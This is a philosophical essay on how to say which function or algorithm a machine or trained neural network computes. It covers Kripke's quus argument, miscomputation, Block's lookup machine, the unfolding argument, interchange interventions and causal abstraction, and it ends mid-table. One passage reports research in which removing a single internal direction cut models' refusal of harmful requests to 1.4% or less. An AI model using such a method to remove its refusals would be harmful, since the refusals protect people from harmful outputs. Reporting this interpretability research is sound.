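So even an ordinary computer doubles and adds two only up to a limit. The philosopher and logician Saul Kripke used facts like this to argue that a machine's physical nature doesn't determine which function it computes. The argument grew out of his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, which introduced a function called "quus". In Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, x quus y is x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has given answers that fit both addition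 and quus. Asked for 68 + 57, this person says 125, and a sceptic asks what in the person's past makes 125 the right way to continue, rather than the 5 that quus would give.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", but he was speaking for himself when he applied it to machines in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs that lecture from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against the view that the mind is to the brain roughly as a program is to a computer, but most of his argument is about computers.

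Suppose we say that a machine multiplies if it gives the product of any two numbers. Real machines have limited storage, and Kripke explained that a machine with a fixed amount of storage can add numbers of any length but cannot multiply them. It can add by reading the digits from right to left and remembering only the carry. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has unlimited storage, but it is an abstract program, and any physical version of it will sometimes malfunction and eventually break down. Over the physical machine's whole life, its outputs fit multiplication no better than they fit "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero for the rest.

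Kripke argued that malfunctioning is not a physical property that an object has on its own. An object malfunctions only when considered as an implementation of some program. This is his answer to the obvious reply that the machine would give the product every time if it never malfunctioned, and Burgess considers it the most important point in the lecture. If the program is for nultiplying, zero is the correct output for two huge numbers, and giving their product would be the malfunction. We overlook this because people design calculators with definite intentions, but a machine that had just fallen from the sky would have no designer to consult.

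In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) thinks that the argument threatens the usual definition of a computer as a physical machine that performs physical computations. He also denies that the argument raises only a weak scepticism, which would leave other sources of evidence available.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defends the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function. He argues that a minor and natural elaboration of the account, which appeals to how the machine would behave under ideal conditions, meets Kripke's criticisms without circularity. Such idealisation is common. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* says that modern computers can compute any function computable by an algorithm "for as long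 as they have time and memory". Whether the appeal is circular depends on whether we can state the ideal conditions without first naming the function.

For some machines, it seems that we can specify the ideal conditions without first saying which function the machine computes. Suppose a machine adds two decimal numbers of any length from right to left. At each place it receives two digits and a carry, so there are 200 possible combinations, and a tester could try them all. The ideal conditions are that the machine keeps the same 200 responses and that the digits continue to arrive. We can state both conditions without mentioning addition, yet together they imply that the machine gives the correct sum for numbers of any length. A machine that computed quus would have to register whether either number had reached 57, and this machine has no state that registers it.

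Kripke could answer that we have still chosen to treat the present responses as normal and later wear as a departure. But we do the same whenever we describe an object's dispositions. For example, a vase is fragile now even if somebody melts it down next year. Stabler's argument seems stronger than Kripke's for machines that repeat a simple operation.

His reply is much less helpful for a trained network. With flawless hardware and unlimited time, the network in the example still gives 17.46 for an input of 50. Extra time makes no difference because the forward pass ends after a fixed number of operations, and extra memory makes no difference because the network contains no instruction that would use it. (Networks that write out intermediate results and read them back are more like ordinary computers in this respect.) Ideal conditions would show which function an adding machine had been partly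 computing, but this network would still give only the values of its learned function.

If we also counted better training as an ideal condition, we would be describing a network that somebody might have produced instead, because more examples would have led to different weights. Similarly, a student who would add correctly after another year at school doesn't yet add correctly. Limiting the ideal conditions to inputs like those in the training data is reasonable, and on those inputs the example network stays within 0.04 of 2x+2. But this restriction excludes exactly the inputs on which 2x+2 differs from its bent alternatives.

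The correct account of what a trained network does is often a function that bends somewhere outside the training range. This reverses the usual situation in Kripke's argument, where nobody believes that a shop calculator follows quus and the sceptic's challenge is to explain why not. The hypothesis "2x+2 up to 5, and something else after that" would have been true, though it would have seemed far-fetched to a tester who had tried only the numbers from 0 to 5 and rounded the outputs.

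### When an output counts as an error

Every output of the network is a correct value of the function it learned, so if 17.46 is an error, as most people would say, it must be an error relative to some other function that the network should have. Kripke made the same point about malfunction. *How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker, 2018) gives an account of computing errors that accepts his point without accepting that there is no fact about what a broken machine computes.

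For Tucker, to miscompute is to compute in a way that violates a norm. A machine with a dead battery computes nothing, so it doesn't miscompute. To explain miscomputation, we therefore need to know both what a system is actually computing and what it should be computing. On Tucker's view, the system's internal structure determines what it actually computes. This computation is the system's input-output profile, provided that the organisation of its parts explains the profile and the description doesn't depend on what the parts are made of. The norm comes at least partly from outside the system, for example from a designer's intentions, the system's role in a larger system, or its evolutionary history.

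His example of a design error resembles the case of a trained network. A designer intends a device to compute a function, f₁, which requires it to distinguish three ranges of voltage, but mistakenly builds it to distinguish only two, so it computes a different function, f₂. The device has been miscomputing since it was first switched on, even though no part has broken or worn out.

Piccinini holds that what a system computes depends on its purpose. Tucker follows most of Piccinini's account of computing mechanisms closely but objects to this part, using the example of three devices of the same type that should all respond to a certain input with 5 volts or less. The first does so, the second gives 9 volts, and the third is so badly damaged that it gives no output. The second seems to compute a different function from the first, and the third doesn't compute at all. Since all three have the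 same purpose, their purpose cannot explain these differences.

Tucker's approach may count the solar system as a computer. He considers this a small disadvantage, because on Piccinini's account the solar system would also compute if a clever enough alien used it to do so. Neither result matters much for networks, because people build and use them to compute.

On Tucker's account, the example network computes f at 50 just as it does at 3, and whether 17.46 is a miscomputation depends on the norm. The designer's intention is an obvious candidate for that norm. Buijsman notes that software has an intended function, which provides a standard of correctness and lets us speak of bugs. But someone who trains a network also chooses a loss and a set of examples, and these may not capture that intention. Judged by the training objective, the example network is very slightly wrong at 4, where its output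 of 10.04 incurs a penalty of 0.0016, but it cannot be wrong at 50, where the loss penalizes no output.

Judging the network by how it is used gives different answers again. Suppose a courier charges two euros plus two euros per kilogram, and uses the network to calculate its prices, rounded to the nearest euro. If the courier accepts only whole-kilogram parcels up to 5 kilograms, the network always gives the right price. If the courier accepts a 50-kilogram parcel, it loses 85 euros, even though the network's weights are the same.

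Buijsman gives the real example of face-recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Investigators traced this to training data that consisted mainly of light-skinned faces. A network can have a low average loss on such data and still fail often on other faces. We call these failures errors because of what people use the systems for.

A network always conforms to its own internal structure, so that structure cannot provide the norm in the same way, but it can provide a norm for the hardware. Buijsman distinguishes the abstract system from any physical run of it, and says that their answers agree as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. If a fault in a chip changed the output for 3 from 8.02 to 9.1, the chip would have miscomputed the learned function, and an engineer would replace it. With 17.46, the chip has computed the learned function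 correctly but that function departs from the target, so an engineer would retrain the network.

Tucker allows that a device could be subject to conflicting norms, and miscompute relative to one but not another. This fits networks well, since a language model that gets a sum wrong may still have predicted well what people tend to write. There may be no single answer to whether its output was an error, but there is an answer for each stated norm.

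### One gate, two functions

We can know everything a device does without knowing which named function it computes. In *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, Fresco (2021) describes an electrical gate with two inputs and one output. Each can be low (1 to 3 volts) or high (4 to 6 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If low means false | If low means true |
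|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | False, false → false | True, true → true |
| Low, high | Low | False, true → false | True, false → true |
| High, low | Low | True, false → false | False, true → true |
| High, high | High | True, true → true | False, false → false |

In the third column the gate computes "and", because the result is true only if both inputs are. In the last column it computes "or", because one true input is enough. No further fact about the gate's behaviour would favour one over the other, and the gate has only one step, so it has no hidden algorithm to discover either.

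Fresco surveys several responses. Joe Dewhurst identifies a computation by its physical properties alone, without classifying it as "and" or "or". On this view, two gates in the same phone perform different computations if their voltage ranges differ even slightly. Dimitri Coelho Mollo instead groups voltages by how the device treats them. A gate that works at 2 to 4 and 5 to 7 volts then performs the same computation as Fresco's, and so does one that works by water pressure. He leaves it to a higher level of description whether that computation is "and" or "or". Fresco objects that this separates computation from the explanations scientists give, such as the finding that a neuron in a locust's visual system multiplies to time the animal's escape from an approaching object.

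Mark Sprevak and Oron Shagrir hold that what a system's states represent helps determine which computation it performs. Fresco's proposal relies on how the system interacts with its environment, and he allows objects outside the system to count as its inputs and outputs.

The gate's environment often determines which function it computes, but not always. For example, a gate in a car could take input from a sensor on each of two doors that gives a high voltage when the door is closed. If the left door and the right door are closed, the gate's output is high and the engine can start. If the left door or the right door is open, the output is low and an alarm sounds. The gate is computing AND for the engine and OR for the alarm at the same time, and there is no more reason to call one its real function than the other.

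Tucker considers it a merit of his kind of theory that it leaves open whether the gate computes "and" or "or", and he seems to be right about this gate. The device determines the pattern of lows and highs, but which function that pattern represents depends on the encoding. The encoding also affects what counts as an error. If the gate should compute "and", it makes no errors when low means false, but it is wrong for two of its four possible inputs when low means true.

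A single unit in a network can behave in the same way. If its inputs a and b are always 0 or 1, a unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The unit computes "and" if 1 means true, but it computes "or" if 0 means true. Programmers choose the encoding for a network's inputs and outputs before training, but nobody chooses one for the units in between. A researcher who finds this unit inside a trained network and reports that it computes "and" has chosen an encoding for it, and a colleague who chose the other encoding could report "or" from the same weights.

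## Systems that behave alike and work differently

An electrical gate has only one step, so once we have listed its inputs and outputs, there is no procedure left to find. Larger systems can compute the same outputs by different procedures, as the two hand-built adding networks do. Several arguments about minds and machines rest on pairs of systems that behave alike but work differently, and researchers have begun to find such pairs among trained networks.

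### A conversation read from a list

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that talks like a person by looking up what to say. He was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type, however it arrives at its replies. This view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

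People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines programmers who list all those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, and store the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth. The machine can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types, so it counts as intelligent on the view Block is attacking. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark before the conversation began.

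Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He argues that some ways of producing the behaviour, such as searching a list, rule intelligence out. But he would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings to consider, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is arguing against a claim about the concept of intelligence, and that one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He also suggests that a smaller machine might be enough. It could use a vocabulary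 of 850 words, store shared conversation openings only once, and imitate a person who gets bored and rambles. But he admits that these tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

Someone could instead revise the view to define intelligence as replying sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on the process inside. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues against him that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Such an argument could appeal to one difference in behaviour, which is that the machine eventually runs out of strings. Block grants that people could perhaps carry on for ever under ideal conditions, but thinks we cannot state those conditions without describing people's mental mechanisms.

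Block's argument does not transfer directly to addition. Someone could agree with him that his machine has the intelligence of a toaster and still say that a machine with a complete list of sums adds, which it does in Cummins's sense of instantiating addition. The example is more useful for claims about algorithms. Looking up a reply is a different procedure from composing one, and we could not tell which a machine was doing from a perfect record of sensible replies.

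### Unfolding a recurrent network

The examples so far are feed-forward networks, in which activity moves only from input to output. In a recurrent network, units also feed back into earlier ones. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to argue against two theories of consciousness. Recurrent Processing Theory holds that recurrent processing is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Integrated Information Theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with φ, a measure that depends on how a system's parts affect one another and is always zero in a feed-forward network.

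The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field depend on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feed-forward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some internal measurement indicates consciousness, because they are still trying to find out how the brain produces it.

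Suppose surgeons replaced the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant that turned the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones. The person would still report hearing rain. If supporters of the two theories accept that the person may still be conscious of sounds, they have given up the theories. If they deny it, no report could count as evidence for or against the theories. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this type are either false or outside science. They exempt theories that identify consciousness with a function, such as making information available throughout the brain, because a feed-forward network can perform the same function.

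For the second premise, Doerig and colleagues rely on universal approximation theorems, which guarantee a close match but not an exact one. The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the match can be exact for networks of on-off units and any chosen number of updates. The method is to copy all the units once for each update, with each copy taking its inputs from the copy before. A recurrent network of ten units that runs for five updates becomes a feed-forward network of sixty units, counting the starting layer.

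He and colleagues reply to Doerig and colleagues that the argument shows only that behaviour cannot decide between two implementations, and that a recording from inside still can. This is correct, but the third premise already allows for it, so the disagreement about consciousness is over the fourth premise. A critic can say that researchers should first learn how people's brain activity corresponds to their reports, and then use brain activity as evidence where reports are in doubt. Doerig and colleagues answer that this could never favour a theory about causal structure, because countless other systems would give the same reports with a different structure. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that IIT separates consciousness from anything measurable. If so, we could not trust the reports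 of experience on which IIT is based.

We can test claims about a network's algorithm without relying on the network's own report. Doubling the input first means computing 2x on the way to the output. If a recording shows that the network holds 6 when the input is 3, and that the output depends on this value, we have direct evidence about the procedure.

### How much evidence an experiment can give

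He and colleagues also describe two systems small enough to work through by hand. The first is a recurrent network of four units. At each update, a unit should switch on if an odd number of the other three are on, but the four units get this right only 78, 80, 83 and 85% of the time. The second is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7% of the time. In both systems, the input is the first unit's starting state. The output is the state two updates later of the first unit in the network and the third unit in the chain.

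To see why the outputs match, write −1 for "on" and +1 for "off". A unit's new state is then the product of the other three states, multiplied by −1 if the unit makes an error. Over two updates, the starting state of the first unit enters the product three times and each of the other starting states enters it twice. Since (−1)² and (+1)² are both 1, the others cancel out, and the output is the input times four possible errors. A unit that is right with probability p contributes 2p − 1 on average, which gives

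0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155.

The output therefore equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 57.8%. Copying twice along the chain gives the same probability.

Yet φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. Roughly, φ measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. The chain's first unit has no incoming connections, so a cut there does no damage. He and colleagues use φ as an example of a quantity that depends on the mechanism and can differ between two systems with the same behaviour, so they don't need IIT to be true.

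How many trials an experiment needs depends on what they call the information distance, D*:

D*(θ) = max over w, inf over θ′, of Σₐ wₐ · KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)

Here θ is the actual mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim under test false. The experimenter assigns a share wₐ of the trials to each action a, such as setting an input and recording a unit. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one trial gives for θ over θ′. D* is the average evidence per trial against the θ′ that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials optimally.

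If the experimenter accepts a probability α of asserting a false claim, establishing a true one takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. With α at 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so a distance D* of 0.1 means at least about thirty trials on average. If the distance is zero, no number of trials is enough. The distance is zero when someone tries to show that the recurrent network has a positive φ but can only set its input and read its output after two updates. It is also zero when someone tries to show from outputs alone that a network doubles before it adds.

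Recording one unit inside the recurrent network gives odds of 20 to 1 against the chain after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. But internal recordings do not help if they leave out something relevant. For example, if researchers never record one of the four units, mechanisms whose φ differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical one-step data.

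### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

He and colleagues also trained thirty recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six binary digits and output after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All thirty reached 100% accuracy. To find which units encoded the running answer, the researchers used interchange interventions, which replace an internal state with the state that another input would have produced.

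For example, suppose the network has read 110, which contains an even number of 1s, and is about to read 011, so it should end on "even". The researchers replace the values of some hidden units with the values those units have after reading 100, which contains an odd number of 1s. If the network now ends on "odd", the intervention has succeeded. A set of units is sufficient if the intervention succeeds on more than 90% of the 512 combinations of digits. The smallest sufficient set had two units in 10 of the networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1.

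The same method works on language models. He and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five other models of the same design. Those five shared a training recipe and differed from one another only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This time the researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each model has 144 heads in twelve layers.

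| Model | Accuracy | Success of best pair | Success of best three | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% | Layers of the smallest set (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7, 8, 8 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
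| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8, 9 |

Equally accurate networks can therefore use different numbers of components to carry the answer. They can still use the same algorithm, even if their circuits differ in size. Imagine a network that tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even with a single unit, which flips at every 1. If someone adds two copies of this unit and makes the output follow the majority, changing the answer requires replacing two units instead of one, but the network still works by flipping at every 1.

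The size also depends on the threshold. Seeds 49 and 343 need two heads at 90% and three at 95%. In one seed model, the size at 95% went from two to three and back again during the second half of training while accuracy stayed at 97% or higher, and it would be odd to say that the model switched algorithms twice. If anything, the seed models look alike, because in every one the pair consists of a head in layer 8 and another one or two layers later. To show that the algorithms differ, researchers would have to compare the steps each model carries out, as others did when they found two procedures for modular addition. Even then, more than one explanation may fit a single network.

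A claim is also harder to establish when the result is close to the threshold. The best three heads in GPT-2 small only just pass 90%, and confirming that three are enough took a median of 93,916 interventions. For seed 81, where the best pair is well above the threshold, confirming that two are enough took 391. Researchers more often average the results over a batch of prompts. When He and colleagues tested this method with 100 prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time.

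The researchers then tested seven newer models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. They recorded each claim and its expected effect before testing it, and confirmed 220 of 223 claims. In one family of models, recalling a country's capital takes two attention heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions, at a threshold of 90%. All three models are at least 99.9% accurate. The researchers also examined five models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. Removing a single direction from a model's internal activity reduced its refusal rate to 1.4% or less. The refusal rates alone would not have shown that the refusals depended on one direction.

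### Two networks that draw the same skull

Counting a network's components reveals little about how it organises its work. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks whose organisation they could see directly. Each network draws one picture by taking each pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returning the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The picture shows the network's output for every pixel, and the researchers could display each hidden unit's activity as a picture too.

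One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from a screen of fifteen. The site then varied the networks behind the chosen images to produce the next generation. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into layers without altering its computation. They then trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures look identical.

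In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetrical only at the output layer, and the hidden units show a patchwork of patterns that mostly look nothing like a skull. Varying a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight the researchers varied only distorted the picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the two networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

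Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation "fractured" because the network handles a single regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because things that should be independent affect one another. They tried combining the trained network's units differently to see whether it would look orderly, but the disorder remained. It also remained in networks that used only ReLUs, and they report the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images.

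The comparison is good evidence that two networks can draw the same picture with very different internal organisation. The weight changes are harder to interpret, because a network with a changed weight is a different network. They show which other pictures a small change can produce, which may matter more for what a network could learn next than for how it draws the skull now. The comparison also does not show that gradient descent always produces internal disorder. Kumar and colleagues attribute the disorder to training towards a single fixed target, and they expect that evolution towards such a target would often produce it too.

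Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models are fractured in this way, and that this limits their creativity and their ability to generalise and keep learning. Their first piece of evidence is from GPT-3, a model from 2020. Asked to total 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They infer that GPT-3 used different algorithms for stationery and for birds. They may be right, but a single adding procedure that sometimes received the wrong numbers could make the same mistake, and the six trials don't show which happened. They also say that such errors may disappear in larger models while the fracture remains, in which case testing the hypothesis would require examining the models' internals.

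### Inferring the mechanism from the behaviour

People often argue in the opposite direction, from a match in behaviour to a match in mechanism. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this pattern in research that uses networks as models of the brain. They set it out as follows:

- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do.
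- This model correlates with the data.
- Therefore, it does what humans do.

The argument is formally valid, but Guest and Martin think nobody really believes its first premise, because very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. They support this with cases where a network fails. Anyone who accepted the premise would also have to accept that a model that does not do what humans do will not correlate with human data. Image classifiers can mistake a panda for a gibbon after changes to the pixels that no human would notice. Researchers usually respond that the model needs different training or an extra mechanism, and they do not conclude that the earlier correlation was never there.

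Guest and Martin hold that a good fit to the data is necessary but not sufficient for a model to share a mechanism with humans. If a model does what humans do, it will fit the data, but inferring a shared mechanism from a good fit commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, we cannot infer from a wet street that it rained, since someone may have washed the street.

Behaviour can still refute a claim about mechanism. The network in the earlier worked example gives the wrong answer for an input of 50, so unless the hardware is faulty, it does not double that input and add two.

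Correct outputs cannot prove that a system uses a particular procedure, but they support one procedure over another when the other would probably have produced different outputs. The size of Block's list matters to this inference, although he could dismiss it as irrelevant to a claim about concepts. A list of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would have 10²⁰ entries. If a network with a few billion weights gets a random sample of these sums right, it almost certainly uses a more compact method than storing each answer separately. Doerig and colleagues make a similar point about brains. Feed-forward networks usually need many more units than their recurrent equivalents, so when the number of neurons is limited, success at a hard enough task can be strong evidence of how a network works.

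Limits on size do not help us choose between 2x+2 and 2(x+1), because both need equally small networks. For some systems, it helps to observe when an output appears as well as what it is. The recurrent network and the chain in He et al. match after two updates, but after one update or three, the output of the network's first unit differs from that of the corresponding unit in the chain. Timing does not help with a feed-forward network, because every input passes through the same number of layers.

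## When a mapping from network to algorithm proves too little

Neither outputs nor timing can show which of two procedures a feed-forward network uses, so researchers have to compare its internal states with the steps of each procedure. The obvious way is to look for a mapping that pairs the network's states with the algorithm's, so that the network goes from one state to the next whenever the algorithm does. Such mappings are far too easy to find to establish that the network implements the algorithm. This problem came to light after philosophers proposed similar accounts of minds and brains in the 1960s.

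### Labels for a cup of tea

Suppose a cup of tea cools from 80 degrees to 79 and then to 78. Someone who doubles 3 and then adds two goes through the numbers 3, 6 and 8. If we let 80 degrees stand for 3, 79 for 6 and 78 for 8, the tea goes through the same states in the same order. If we let 79 degrees stand for 4 instead, the tea's states match adding one and then doubling. The tea does neither calculation, but an account that requires only a mapping doesn't rule out these labels.

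Hilary Putnam, who had proposed a mapping account in 1967, used this kind of relabelling in 1988 to argue that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (an abstract machine with a limited number of states). If the automaton returns to an earlier state, we can give two physical states the same label. John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules would match the program. If they are right, we learn nothing about a network from being told that it implements an algorithm.

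David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping must also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. The labels on the tea cover only one run, with the input 3. A system that doubles its input and adds two would have ended on 10 if the input had been 4, and the labels give us no reason to think the tea would have done so.

Chalmers also required the states to have parts. He described computations as combinatorial state automata, in which each state is a list of values instead of a single label. For example, a machine that adds from right to left has two digits and a carry at each place. To implement this procedure, a system needs a separate part for each of these values, and the causal links between the parts must match the procedure, so a cup of tea doesn't implement it because no part of the tea holds the carry.

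### Implementation as causal abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use causal models to make Chalmers's requirement more precise. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that determines its value from the values of others. We intervene on a variable by overriding its mechanism and holding the variable at a chosen value. In an interchange intervention, that value is the one the variable takes on another input.

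Their main example is a task that David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject is shown two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not succeeded, and some psychologists have argued that it requires symbols. A simple circuit can do it with three XNOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ. One gate compares inputs A₁ and A₂ and outputs B₁, another compares inputs A₃ and A₄ and outputs B₂, and a third compares B₁ and B₂ and outputs the answer, C.

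For a network to implement this circuit, interventions on the network must have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the circuit:

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i)).

L is the network and H is the circuit. The map τ translates the network's states into the circuit's, and ω does the same for interventions. This is like Cummins's Tower Bridge condition for instantiating a function, except that the two routes must also agree when someone changes an intermediate state.

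In the simplest case, each variable in the circuit has its own group of units in the network, the groups don't overlap, and a rule gives each variable's value from the state of its group. We can ignore any units left over. If the equation holds for such a grouping, the circuit is a "constructive abstraction" of the network.

### One input and one intervention

Geiger and colleagues give a small ReLU network for which this is true. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units, and one output. The first hidden layer has two units for each pair of inputs:

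ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If the inputs are 0 or 1, the first two units add up to 0 when x₁ and x₂ match and to 1 when they differ. Call this total p, and the total of the other two units q. The second hidden layer holds ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output is

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything greater means "no". (The paper prints the last two weights as 0.99 without the minus signs. With those weights, the input (0, 1, 0, 1) would give 1.98, which means "no", although neither pair matches and the answer should be "yes". A formula for a larger version of the network, in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), has the minus signs.)

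| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Output y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

B₁ corresponds to the first two units of the first hidden layer, and B₂ to the other two. Each is 1 if its two units are equal. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

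In the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches. The first hidden layer holds (1, 0, 0, 0), so p is 1, q is 0 and the output is 0.01, or "no". For a second input, (0, 0, 0, 1), the layer would hold (0, 0, 0, 1). If we copy the last two of these values into the run on the first input, the layer holds (1, 0, 0, 1). Both p and q are now 1, the output is 0, and the answer changes to "yes".

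The circuit gives the same result. On the first input, B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1. Replacing B₂ with its value from the second input, 0, gives the last gate two zeros, and it outputs 1, which also means "yes". Every other such swap leads to one of the table's four rows, so the network and the circuit always agree. *Causal Abstraction* does the same for the larger network, which compares three shapes instead of zeros and ones. There are 81 inputs and more than half a million ways to replace both B₁ and B₂ with values from two other inputs. A computer check confirmed that the network and the algorithm match in every case.

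The tea would fail this test. If we warmed it from 79 degrees back to 80 halfway through, the labels would imply that it should end on 5 (3 plus 2), but no temperature stands for 5.

### Networks that need a rotation

Somebody chose this network's weights so that it would match the circuit. Training tends to spread each piece of information over many units, so a trained network may not have a separate group of units for each variable.

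*Causal Abstraction* gives a small example of this problem. A model takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs' coordinates on axes tilted by 20 degrees, so the input (0, 1) becomes (0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) becomes (1.28, 0.60). The output unit multiplies the two values by about 1.28 and 0.60, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is 2.

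Suppose the input is (0, 1), and we want to replace the 0 with the 1 from a run on (1, 1). The output should then change from 0 to 1. If we copy only the first hidden unit from that run, the layer holds (1.28, 0.94), the total is 2.20 and the output remains 0. Copying the second unit as well would replace both inputs, not just the first. But if we turn the axes back, replace the first coordinate with the one from the (1, 1) run and tilt them again, the layer holds (1.28, 0.60) and the output is 1.

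Turning the axes is one example of an alignment map, which is a reversible way to recode a layer's activity as the same number of new coordinates. Researchers recode the layer, replace some of the coordinates, convert the result back into activity, and run the rest of the network.

Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study of a network trained on the matching task found no groups of units that corresponded directly to the circuit's variables. The circuit did match after a rotation of the hidden layer. Researchers found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until interventions on the new coordinates have the effects expected from the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, concludes that the network "truly implements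 a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some permitted recoding. They deliberately leave open which recodings to permit, so their account is incomplete until we specify them.

### If any recoding is permitted

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a network that solves a task can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm for that task if the alignment map is unrestricted. The theorem requires five assumptions and covers interventions that use values the network's inputs can produce.

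| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends | It holds for text and digital images, but not for inputs that vary continuously |
| Different inputs never lead to the same state of a hidden layer | A ReLU can turn many different totals into zero |
| In each layer, there is some state that would lead to each possible output | Some language models may be unable to output certain words |
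| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer | The network may be too shallow or too narrow |
| The network solves the task | It may be untrained or too small |

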